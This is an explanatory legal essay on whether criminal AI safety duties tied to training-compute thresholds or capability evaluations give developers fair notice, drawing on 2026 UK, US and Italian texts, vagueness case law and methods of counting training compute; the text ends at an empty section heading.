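# Legal Certainty When Criminal AI Safety Duties Depend on Capability Evaluations or Compute

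## How a criminal duty can come to depend on a model's tier

Legal certainty is the principle that people should be able to know what the law requires of them before they act. It matters most in criminal law, where a mistake can lead to prison. Legislators in several countries want to put heavier duties on the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models than on everyone else, and some want to back those duties with criminal penalties. This requires sorting models into classes, usually by measuring either the computation used to make a model or what the model can do in tests. Both measurements can be wrong, so a developer may release a model in the honest belief that it falls in the lightly regulated class and later find out that it did not.

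### Compute, evaluations and tiers

A modern AI model consists largely of a vast set of numbers, which computers adjust repeatedly as they process training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the largest models, it now exceeds 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is only a rough guide to danger, since two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

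A capability evaluation directly tests what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as cyberattack or weapons development. Testers might give the model forty hacking exercises and count how many it solves. The score depends partly on the testers, because a model that fails an exercise when given only a bare instruction may succeed once they supply software tools, a better prompt, more attempts or some extra training. This work, which researchers call elicitation, aims to bring out the most that the model can do. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that nobody has yet found how to draw it out.

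A tier is a class of models that carries its own set of duties, and a threshold is the line between one tier and the next. The trigger is the fact that brings a duty into force, such as a model's training compute passing a certain figure. If a developer places a model in too low a tier (a false negative), the model is released without precautions that the law required. Placing it too high (a false positive) leads to needless precautions or keeps a useful model from being released.

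### The parts of an offence

Most criminal offences have a conduct part and a mental part, and many also have defences. In the offence of selling alcohol to a child, the conduct part is the sale together with a circumstance, the buyer's age, that makes the sale a crime. The mental part is whatever the seller must have intended, known, risked or carelessly overlooked. Some legislatures require proof that the seller knew the buyer was a child. Others impose strict liability as to age, so the prosecution need not prove anything about the seller's state of mind on that point. The seller may then have a defence if they took proper care, for instance by asking for identification.

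A model's tier would be a circumstance of the offence, like the buyer's age in the offence of selling restricted goods to a minor. Developers know that they have released a model, but they can be wrong about its tier, just as a shopkeeper can be wrong about a buyer's age. A shopkeeper can ask for a document that proves the buyer's age, but no such document exists for a model's tier unless the state issues one.

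A criminal offence can depend on a model's tier in several ways. A statute may make it a crime to release a tier 2 model. It may instead require developers of tier 2 models to take precautions, and punish those who do not. Or an official may decide that a model is too dangerous and give the developer an order. The crime is then disobeying that order, so the developer at least knows that the duty exists.

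A failure-to-prevent offence instead punishes an organisation for not stopping a given harm or someone else's wrong. Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence when a person associated with it pays a bribe to win it business, even if no director knew. The company has a defence if it proves it had adequate procedures against bribery. Parliament reused this design for tax evasion in 2017 and for fraud in 2023. A legislature could apply it to AI by punishing a company whose staff release a tier 2 model without precautions, unless the company had reasonable procedures for testing and classifying its models. The trial would then depend more on the quality of the testing than on whether the company got the tier right.

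### The law in December 2026

The best-known laws on the largest AI models do not use criminal penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also sets civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's frontier law appears to use civil penalties too. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models face administrative fines from the European Commission of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

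Three texts of 2026, one British, one American and one Italian, go further. Only the Italian one is law.

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote the British text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* (draft of May 2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, presented it on 8 September as a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an individual member rather than the government. Figueiredo (2026) reported that day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government will not back the bill but remains open to narrower measures on national security. Private members' bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The definition of superintelligence that the firm quotes from the bill in Parliament differs from the May draft's only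 in using "capability" instead of "capabilities", which does not change the substance.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on 3 September 2026. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described it as forthcoming. Their short accompanying summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave a definition and the penalties but no statutory clauses, so any reading of the offence based on the summary is provisional. Pinsent Masons rate the bill's chances as poor because it conflicts with the policy of the Trump administration and of the Republican majority in Congress.

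Italy's government approved a draft decree in June 2026 and the final text on 4 August. The resulting Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, in force since 30 September, adds an Article 437-bis to the Penal Code (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026).

| Text | Trigger | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
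|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill (May 2026 draft) | An AI system that can seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Life imprisonment | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| US bill (September 2026 summary) | An AI system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | 20 years' imprisonment | "Corporate death penalty" |
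| Italy, Article 437-bis (in force) | A "high-risk" AI system under the EU AI Act that lacks required safety measures, with danger as the result | 8 years' imprisonment; 10 for tampering with a system | A fine of about €1.5 million in the June 2026 draft, with bans such as exclusion from public contracts |

Under the British draft from May, a person can receive a life sentence for developing a superintelligent system, intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk, or for intentionally deploying or operating one. Clause 18 extends the same penalties to "precursor accelerants", which must include work towards AI systems that carry out AI research largely on their own. Work with that aim is an offence even if no dangerous model exists. A court that convicts someone of developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system must also order that the model be forfeited and, normally,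 destroyed.

Clause 13 comes closest to a duty that depends on a tier. It requires the Secretary of State to prescribe precautions against "material improvements" in certain AI capabilities, including cyberattack and manipulating people. Anyone who fails to take those precautions without reasonable excuse commits an offence. The penalty is a fine, and the draft leaves the amount and the percentage of turnover to later regulations. The offence is in clause 13(9), but the penalty clause mistakenly refers to clause 13(7), which covers the Secretary of State's duty to review an assessment. A developer who followed the cross-reference would find no stated penalty for the breach. English courts do correct obvious drafting errors, though more cautiously in penal statutes.

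Under the May draft, a criminal duty can also arise from an official order. Clause 29 lets the minister give a developer an emergency direction if the minister reasonably believes that a dangerous skill in the developer's system has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The direction must state its grounds, including the supporting evidence, and name the activities or systems it covers. Disobeying it without reasonable excuse carries up to two years in prison. The judgement about capability is still uncertain, but the minister makes it, and the developer is told of it before it can commit the offence.

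Compute has only a supporting role in the British text. The minister must list it as a "precursor resource", and designated suppliers must keep registers of who receives it and how much. A supplier who breaks those rules faces a civil penalty, although deliberate concealment is a crime. The draft contains no figure in FLOP.

In the American summary, Sanders and Casar propose to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. The pause may matter more to companies operating today. The penalties cover attempts to violate or circumvent either prohibition, and the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders likens them to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary defines only superintelligence, so a developer cannot tell which models count as advanced, and therefore which training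 runs could lead to prison during the pause. It also does not explain the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means the forced dissolution of a company.

The Italian legislature attached the offence in Article 437-bis to "high-risk" systems, which the AI Act identifies mainly by their use, for example in hiring, credit or critical infrastructure. The Act has separate rules for large general-purpose models, with a compute threshold among its tests. Neither a count of operations nor an evaluation score determines whether a system is high-risk. The offence also reaches far beyond AI developers. In *AI*, a June 2026 account of the draft, Piva counts professional users among those at risk and suggests that they protect themselves by demanding certificates and incident reports from their suppliers.

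Misclassification alone cannot produce a conviction in Italy. Rinaldini (2026) describes the main offence as one of omission and of concrete danger, so the prosecution must show a real danger as well as a missing safeguard. According to NT+ Diritto, leaving out technical safety measures or human oversight carries a sentence under the decree of one to five years if the danger is to life or to public or individual safety, and two to eight years if it is to the security of the state. The June draft also applied the two-to-eight-year range to danger to public safety, according to the government's explanatory report in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026).

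The requirement of danger narrows the offence, but a company cannot work out from it in advance which safeguards are enough. Piva points out that a judge must decide whether the missing measures would have been adequate to prevent the kind of malfunction in question. According to the Senato della Repubblica document, EU proposals to postpone some of the AI Act's obligations were already well advanced in June. If a duty under the Act does not yet apply, it is debatable whether Italian criminal law already requires the matching safeguard.

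Companies are liable under a separate provision, the new Article 25-vicies of Legislative Decree 231 of 2001. A company is liable only if someone in it, senior or junior, committed the underlying crime in its interest or to its advantage, which can be as simple as saving money on safety checks or launching earlier. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* stresses that a formal breach of the AI Act or an isolated algorithmic error is not enough. Under Decree 231, a company can defend itself by showing that it had a suitable compliance programme and actually used it. The British failure-to-prevent offences have a similar defence.

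As far as the American summary shows, none of the three texts makes a FLOP threshold the trigger for a crime. Those thresholds appear in the laws with civil and administrative penalties. A statute that attached criminal penalties to tiers like California's would go a step further, and an invented case helps show what it would involve.

### An invented case

A statute makes it a crime to release a "tier 2" model without taking specified precautions. A model is in tier 2 if its training compute is above 10^26 FLOP or it succeeds on at least half of a class of dangerous tasks. Every other model is in tier 1, for which the statute requires no precautions.

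A developer estimates the training compute of its new model at 9×10^25 FLOP, 10% below the threshold. It then tests the model on 40 tasks from the dangerous class. The model solves 17 of them (42.5%), three fewer than half. The developer releases the model as tier 1 and takes none of the precautions.

Six months later, testers try the same model with better elicitation. It solves 26 of 40 tasks, or 65%.

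Nobody altered the model in the meantime. If "succeeds" refers to what the model could do under the best available testing, or under testing that nobody had yet devised, then the developer released a tier 2 model and committed the crime on the day of release. If it refers to the result of a proper test at the time, the release was lawful. Even then, the developer has a new problem, because the model is still on offer and has now scored 26. Under a rule like clause 10 of the British draft, which treats a continuing activity as an offence on each day it goes on, every further day of availability could be a separate offence. The developer also can't rely on the compute figure as much as it seems, because the model would cross the compute threshold too if the true total were a little over 11% above the estimate.

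## What fair notice requires of a criminal statute

If prosecutors charged the developer in the invented case, its lawyers would probably start by arguing that nobody can be sure of obeying the statute. It makes a crime depend on whether a model "succeeds" on half of a class of dangerous tasks, but does not specify who tests the model or how hard they must try.

Courts in many countries recognise some form of the argument that a criminal statute is too unclear to give fair notice. In the United States, a judge can declare such a statute void for vagueness. In Europe, the argument rests on the legality principle, which allows the state to punish people only under a law that was in force and clear enough when they acted. Defendants seldom win on either ground, because judges tolerate considerable imprecision even when the offence carries a long prison sentence.

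### The American test

A conviction violates the constitutional guarantee of due process if the statute either fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids or has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

The classic statement of the notice requirement is in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma had made it a crime for contractors on state projects to pay less than "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". The rule appeared numerical but was too vague, because employers in one area paid a range of wages for the same work and nobody could say how far a locality extended. The Supreme Court held a statute invalid if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". It also noted that courts had upheld statutes whose words had a technical meaning well known to the people they covered. A legislature regulating AI developers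 could rely on such terms, but only if developers use them consistently.

In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court upheld a city's ban on noise that disturbs a school in session. Justice Marshall wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". On enforcement, he warned that a vague law leaves police officers, judges and juries to settle questions of policy case by case.

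*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California law that required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when a police officer asked for it. Edward Lawson, whom police had stopped about 15 times in less than two years, challenged the law and won because it let each officer decide what counted as credible and reliable.

The invented statute has a similar weakness. A prosecutor who may choose the testers has some power over the result. Suppose two developers release equally capable models, and each model scores 17 out of 40 on its developer's own test. If the authorities commission a better test of only one model, only that model's developer will appear to have committed a crime.

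Statutes may still leave people to judge matters of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), businessmen charged under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, argued that they could not know in advance how much restraint of trade was too much. Justice Holmes rejected the argument, observing that under many laws "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. A driver, for example, has to judge what speed is reckless. A legislature therefore need not express an AI threshold as a number for the offence to be valid.

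### An unclear fact and a fact that is hard to prove

For AI tiers, the most useful distinction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008). Congress had made it a crime to offer or solicit material in a way that reflects the belief, or is meant to make someone else believe, that it is child pornography. An appeals court found this too vague, giving the example of an email entitled "Good pics of kids in bed" with a photograph of toddlers in pyjamas. The sender might be a proud grandparent or a child molester looking to trade.

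The Supreme Court reversed that decision. The justices reasoned that close cases can arise under almost any statute, and that the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt deals with them. A statute is vague if it is unclear what fact the prosecution has to prove, but not merely because that fact is sometimes hard to prove. The Court had earlier struck down a law that relied on whether conduct was "annoying", which is a subjective judgement. Whether someone held a belief, by contrast, has a true or false answer, even if a jury may find it hard to determine.

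The invented case contains doubts of both kinds.

| Doubt | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was the true training compute above 10^26 FLOP? | Hard to prove | The total is a definite number, provided the statute settles which operations count |
| Which tasks belong to the "class of dangerous tasks"? | Unclear | No list or description fixes the class |
| Would a model that solved 17 of 40 sampled tasks solve half of the whole class? | Hard to prove | Once the class and the test conditions are fixed, more testing can narrow the doubt |
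| Has a model solved a task if it manages it once in ten attempts? | Unclear | "Succeeds" fits either answer |
| Which tools, prompts and extra training may the testers use? | Unclear | The score depends on the answer, and nothing in the statute settles it |
| Did the developer's staff count the 17 successes correctly? | Hard to prove | Logs and witnesses can settle it |

Sampling alone can create a lot of doubt about a model's capability. A model that would solve exactly half of a large class of tasks would solve 17 or fewer of a random 40 about 21% of the time. This is a weakness in the evidence, and it should help the accused at trial, because jurors who think the model may be below the threshold ought to acquit.

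More testing of the same kind would not remove the doubt about elicitation. The scores of 17 and 26 could both be perfectly accurate, because they measure different things, and the statute leaves open which one counts. In *Williams*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated this kind of doubt as vagueness.

*Williams* offers developers limited reassurance because the hidden facts in that case were the accused's own beliefs and intentions, which the accused knew even if a jury had trouble discovering them. A developer may not know its model's tier and may have no reliable way to find out before release. With a precise definition, the developer would know what the rule is but could still break it without realising. American courts mostly rely on the mental element of the offence to address that danger.

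### Facts about an imagined world

If a statute defined "succeeds" by what a model could do under the best possible elicitation, the word would in theory refer to a single fact. But nobody could ever show that a model was below the threshold, since someone might always find a better elicitation method.

American courts have been wary of crimes that depend on hypothetical conditions. In *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), Kentucky allowed certain businesses to combine and fix prices, so long as the price did not depart from the product's "real value". The Kentucky courts took this to mean the price in a fair market without the combination. Holmes, who had written *Nash* a year earlier, found the rule unconstitutional because sellers had to guess what people would have paid in a market that did not exist.

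The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the leading modern example. Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, a felon caught with a gun faces at least 15 years in prison if he has three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offence. One clause defined "violent felony" to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson had an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The Court's earlier decisions required the sentencing judge to imagine the "ordinary case" of that crime and estimate its risk, rather than consider how dangerous Johnson's own conduct had been.

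The Court struck the clause down because it combined two uncertainties. Judges had no reliable way to work out what the ordinary case looked like or how risky it was, and they did not know how much risk was enough. Either uncertainty alone might have been tolerable. The majority also relied on the Court's failure, over nine years and four earlier decisions, to settle on a usable test, and on lower courts' disagreement about what kind of inquiry to conduct. It treated this disagreement as much stronger evidence of vagueness than a split over whether the clause covered a particular crime.

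If two laboratories follow the same protocol and get slightly different scores, a court has a close case. The statute is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge if specialists in AI testing cannot agree whether the test should include extra training of the model.

In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that it generally did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did on a particular occasion. An AI offence would therefore be less open to a vagueness challenge if the jury had to judge a particular model in a specified test than if it had to imagine how a typical model would behave with typical users. The invented statute at least sets the required capability at half the tasks. A trigger such as "poses a serious risk in ordinary use" would leave unclear both how to measure the risk and how much is enough.

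The "best possible elicitation" definition is harder to classify because it concerns a real model under a hypothetical test. If testers later get a score of 26, prosecutors can cite a real event. The developer's objection would be strongest if the testers used a method that nobody had invented when the model was released.

It is also uncertain which developers could raise the objection. In *Johnson*, the Court said that a vague provision does not survive simply because some conduct clearly falls within it. Its example was an old law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, which was void even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable. In *Williams*, however, the Court had repeated the usual rule that people whose conduct a statute clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague for others. A developer whose own test gave 39 out of 40 would have a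 weak case under that rule, while the developer with 17 would have a much stronger one.

A court may be able to avoid the constitutional question by applying the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The court would then read "succeeds" as success in a proper test at the time of release. Developers cannot count on this, because courts usually turn to lenity only after the statute's text, structure and purpose have failed to give an answer, and the purpose of a safety law may favour the broader reading. Nor does anyone suggest that the Constitution compels lenity, according to *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review.

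### European, English and Canadian tests

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars states from convicting people of acts that were not crimes at the time. The European Court of Human Rights also requires the law to be accessible and foreseeable, a test it set out in a press freedom case, *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979). People must be able to find the law and, "if need be with appropriate advice", foresee the consequences of their conduct to a reasonable degree. The court accepted that absolute certainty is impossible.

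Published judgments can help make a criminal offence foreseeable, even when the statute is broadly worded. *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) concerned a Jehovah's Witness whom Greek courts had convicted of proselytism under such a law. The European Court found a breach of religious freedom but no breach of Article 7, partly because published Greek judgments had already explained the offence. The first developers charged under a new AI offence would have no such judgments to consult.

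*Cantoni v. France* (1996) is probably the closest European precedent for a dispute about tiers. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptics. French law allowed only pharmacies to sell "medicinal products", and a court convicted him of violating this rule. He argued that the legal definition of "medicinal products" was too imprecise, and French trial courts had disagreed about such products.

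The European Court ruled against Cantoni. It reasoned that legislative categories often have grey areas at the edges, which do not breach Article 7 if the law is clear enough in the large majority of cases. The precision required also depends on the field and on who has to obey the law. Professionals are used to proceeding with great caution and can be expected to take special care in assessing the risks of their work. France's highest criminal court had long taken a broad view of the definition, so with proper legal advice Cantoni should have realised that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

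A large AI developer looks like the kind of professional the Court had in mind. It has lawyers, and it knows that a score of 17 is close to 20. But legal advice can help it less than it could have helped Cantoni. His lawyers could have read the judgments and told him how courts were likely to classify vitamin C. A developer's lawyers can explain what "succeeds" probably means, but they cannot predict what the model will do when someone finds a better prompt. If developers routinely built models close to the threshold, borderline cases would also be common, and the law might not be clear in the large majority of cases.

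When there is no precedent, the European Court of Human Rights may expect more caution from a professional. In *Soros v. France* (2011), George Soros argued that French insider-trading law had been too unclear when he bought shares in the bank Société Générale. The Court held by four votes to three that an investor of his experience should have been especially careful because no comparable case had come before the French courts. The Court could apply the same reasoning to an AI company.

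The European Union's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Intertanko* (2008). Shipping organisations challenged a directive that required penalties for polluting the sea through "serious negligence", arguing that the phrase was too uncertain. The court disagreed, taking it to mean a patent breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met, given their knowledge, abilities and situation. It accepted general standards where the law has to cover situations that nobody can list in advance. An AI statute could use such a standard to judge how carefully a developer had tested its model.

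English judges apply much the same principle and have used it to limit old offences. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), prosecutors charged a man with public nuisance for sending 538 racist letters and packages to separate people. The House of Lords held that the offence was clear enough, but only if it required a common injury to the public, which separate letters did not cause. Lord Bingham said that judges may develop the law step by step but may not create new offences, or widen old ones, to punish conduct that was not criminal before. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to extend the invented offence to a model that was only "nearly" in tier 2.

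*R v Misra* (2004) involved a doubt closer to the one in *Williams*. Two doctors failed to diagnose and treat a patient's infection after knee surgery, and the patient died. A jury convicted them of manslaughter by gross negligence. On appeal, they argued that the offence was circular because jurors were in effect told to convict if they thought the negligence bad enough to be a crime. The Court of Appeal held that the elements of the offence were clear. It treated whether the doctors had been grossly negligent as a question of fact for the jury, and held that the difficulty of predicting the jury's answer did not make the law uncertain.

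Canada's Supreme Court asks whether a law gives enough guidance for legal debate. In *R v Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society* (1992), pharmacists faced charges of conspiring to lessen competition "unduly". The judges upheld the law because courts could reason about that word using the statute's purpose and the structure of the market. They thought a criminal law must mark out an area of risk, so that people know when they are getting close to it. The developer with a compute estimate 10% below the threshold and a test score three tasks short would struggle to claim that it had no such warning. Its better argument is that the statute gives lawyers no basis for debating how much elicitation is enough.

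### When a fine counts as a criminal penalty

These protections may also apply to AI laws that are not formally criminal. Under the European Convention, a state cannot avoid the guarantees of criminal law by calling a punishment administrative. In *Engel v. Netherlands* (1976), a case about military discipline, the European Court of Human Rights set out three criteria:

1. How national law classifies the offence. If national law calls it criminal, that settles the matter.
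2. The nature of the offence, including whether the rule applies to people generally and whether the sanction is meant to punish and deter.
3. The nature and severity of the penalty that the person risks.

Either of the last two criteria can be enough, and the penalty does not have to be severe. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the Court treated a fine of 60 Deutschmarks for careless driving as criminal, although German law classed it as a regulatory matter. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), it did the same with a €6 million fine from a competition authority. The EU's Court of Justice has also adopted the criteria.

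The AI Act's fines for providers of general-purpose models would probably count as criminal on this approach, because they are meant to deter and can be very large. A provider could then argue that the rule it broke was not foreseeable, even though the Act does not make such a breach a criminal offence. This protection might be somewhat weaker than in an ordinary prosecution. In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), a tax surcharge case, the European Court said that fair-trial guarantees need not apply with full force outside the "hard core" of criminal law.

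American courts give more weight to the civil label and usually judge civil statutes less strictly for vagueness, but they make exceptions where the consequences are grave. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the reasoning of *Johnson* to strike down a similar clause in immigration law. Four of the five justices in the majority thought deportation was serious enough to require the criminal standard, even though it is formally a civil matter.

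### Vagueness claims against AI laws so far

No American court appears to have ruled on whether a compute or capability threshold is vague. The early cases concern other kinds of AI law, and companies owned by Elon Musk brought most of them.

The fullest ruling so far is in *X.AI v. Bonta*, where xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He conceded that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear on its own, but noted that a precise list of topics followed it. xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset", and the judge replied that the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy,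 2026) reproduces much of the order.

AI developers will probably face that last argument more often, because several publish safety policies that describe dangerous capabilities and how they test for them. A company that has written its own definition of a dangerous cyber capability will have trouble persuading a judge that the phrase has no clear meaning.

xAI had challenged the law only as it applied to its own business, so the judge would not consider difficulties that it had not shown it faced. He left some questions open, among them whether "training" data and "development" data differ, and said that evidence of how the industry uses those words could matter. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) adds that he did allow xAI to sue before any enforcement, because it had complied only in part and the state would not rule out action against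 it. xAI has appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Under the judge's approach, a developer whose model was far below a tier threshold might be unable to complain of doubts that arise only near it.

xAI challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" were poorly defined and that this vagueness invited arbitrary enforcement by the state's attorney general, as Mealey's reported in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. No court ruled on that argument. In April 2026, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at both sides' request, according to HR Dive (2026). Colorado then repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one.

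Minnesota's law against using deepfakes to influence elections carries criminal penalties. In April 2025, X Corp., Musk's social media company, asked a federal judge to declare the law impermissibly vague, among other objections (The Star, *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns*, 2025). In December 2025, the judge refused to rule for X at an early stage because the company had not shown that the law could harm it in a way that gave it the right to sue (Law360, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, 2025).

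A separate Minnesota law, with civil penalties, bans AI tools that "nudify" photographs of real people. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) responds to xAI's arguments against the law, which include free speech and the absence of any mental element. A district judge refused to block the law in September 2026, mainly because xAI had sued late and the public interest favoured the state. On 2 October an appeals court suspended enforcement during the appeal in a one-sentence order without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Neither order helps to settle what counts as vague.

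While Illinois's frontier AI bill awaited the governor's signature, the law firm Akerman analysed how a vagueness challenge to it might go. The firm found ambiguity in the phrases "expert-level assistance", "materially contribute" and "meaningful human oversight", rather than in the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It still expected a challenge to be difficult, partly because courts are more lenient with civil statutes. A criminal offence that used the same phrases would not get that leniency.

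## Training compute as the trigger

A threshold such as 10^26 operations seems to give developers ideal notice of whether a duty applies. They can compare their planned training compute with it in advance, and no official has to judge what the model can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, prefer easily measured metrics partly because they leave less doubt about which models a rule covers. Outsiders can also check a developer's total, since a company that rents out chips knows how much compute its customer used without seeing the model or its training data.

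But the wage law in *Connally* also looked numerical, and it failed partly because it was unclear which wages counted. A compute threshold likewise requires developers to know which operations to include in the total, as well as how many there were.

### Estimating the total

When Heim and Koessler wrote, no standard method for measuring training compute existed. Two methods now appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the design of the model:

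training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the small pieces of data, often parts of words, that the model trains on. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and another four to work out how to adjust it. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 1.5×10^13 tokens therefore takes about 9×10^25 FLOP, which is the developer's estimate in the invented case.

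The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token, but many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If this model used a tenth of them, the total would be about 9×10^24, and using the full parameter count in the formula would overstate it tenfold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

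Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose the developer runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 130 days. The chips perform about 9×10^25 operations at 40% utilisation and about 1.01×10^26 at 45%. The model enters tier 2 at about 44.5%. Before the run starts, the developer can only forecast utilisation, which falls whenever chips break down or wait for data.

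The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the estimate is 9×10^25, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3×10^25 to 1.17×10^26, so the developer could meet the Commission's standard of accuracy and still be over a threshold of 10^26. The estimate would have to be below about 7.7×10^25 for the whole margin to fall below the threshold.

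The 30% margin sets how accurate an estimate must be, but it does not raise the threshold for a developer whose honest estimate turns out too low. A legislature that used the margin in a criminal offence would have to decide whether an estimate within that margin is a defence.

Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measuring compute was unimportant because the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% difference in measured compute amounts to about ten weeks of growth. A regulator monitoring the largest models can tolerate that imprecision, but a criminal court can't, because it has to decide whether one particular model exceeded the threshold.

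By the time of release, a developer with good records knows how long the chips ran and how heavily they were used. It therefore has a better chance of calculating training compute correctly if the offence is releasing a model than if the offence is starting to train one. Under the distinction drawn in *Williams*, any remaining doubt is about the facts, not the law.

### Which operations count

To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If a run repeats the whole prediction step, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The total in the invented case then rises from 9×10^25 to 1.2×10^26. The Commission does not count this repeated work. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the transparency law with the 10^26 threshold, does not specify whether to count it. If a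 criminal statute used California's wording, the parties could agree on every fact about the run and still disagree about whether it crossed the threshold.

There are several gaps of this kind:

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
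| Training a larger "teacher" model | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | Not counted | Unclear |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Testing the finished model | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller, selected set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave both out of the count because they usually added about 1% to the original training compute, and at most about 14% among the language models they knew of. Adding 1% would leave the invented model in tier 1, but adding 14% would take it to about 1.03×10^26. Developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning since 2024, so excluding it would now miss a large part of some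 models' training.

The California Legislature included both stages in the text of the law, which avoids an ambiguity in President Biden's since-rescinded executive order on AI. The order used the same threshold but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*.

Because later training counts, a developer can cross the threshold by updating a model it has already released. If the invented developer releases its model at 9×10^25 and each monthly update adds 2×10^24, the sixth update takes the model over the threshold. The Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model and expects the developer to keep a running total. A company that checked the figure only at first release could commit an offence through a routine update.

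Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. The Commission counts the computing used to generate it, including for samples that the developer rejected. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. Computing used in an experiment that completely fails to produce such data does not count, since the only benefit is what the staff learned. The boundary between a rejected sample and a failed experiment may not always be obvious.

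Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger teacher, and the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less training. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that California may have to add the teacher's training compute to the student's, because a developer could otherwise train a large model, distil it and release only the small one. A legislature could write that rule into a criminal statute. Without such a rule, a prosecutor would have to ask the court to count compute used to train a different model, and the accused could reasonably object that the statute gave no notice of this.

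All these doubts concern the law, and better drafting could remove most of them. The Commission's list is a useful start, but the Commission considers a complete list impossible because techniques change so quickly, so it also gives a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A developer who followed the list would have good evidence of care but might still have counted its compute incorrectly.

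### Base models from other companies

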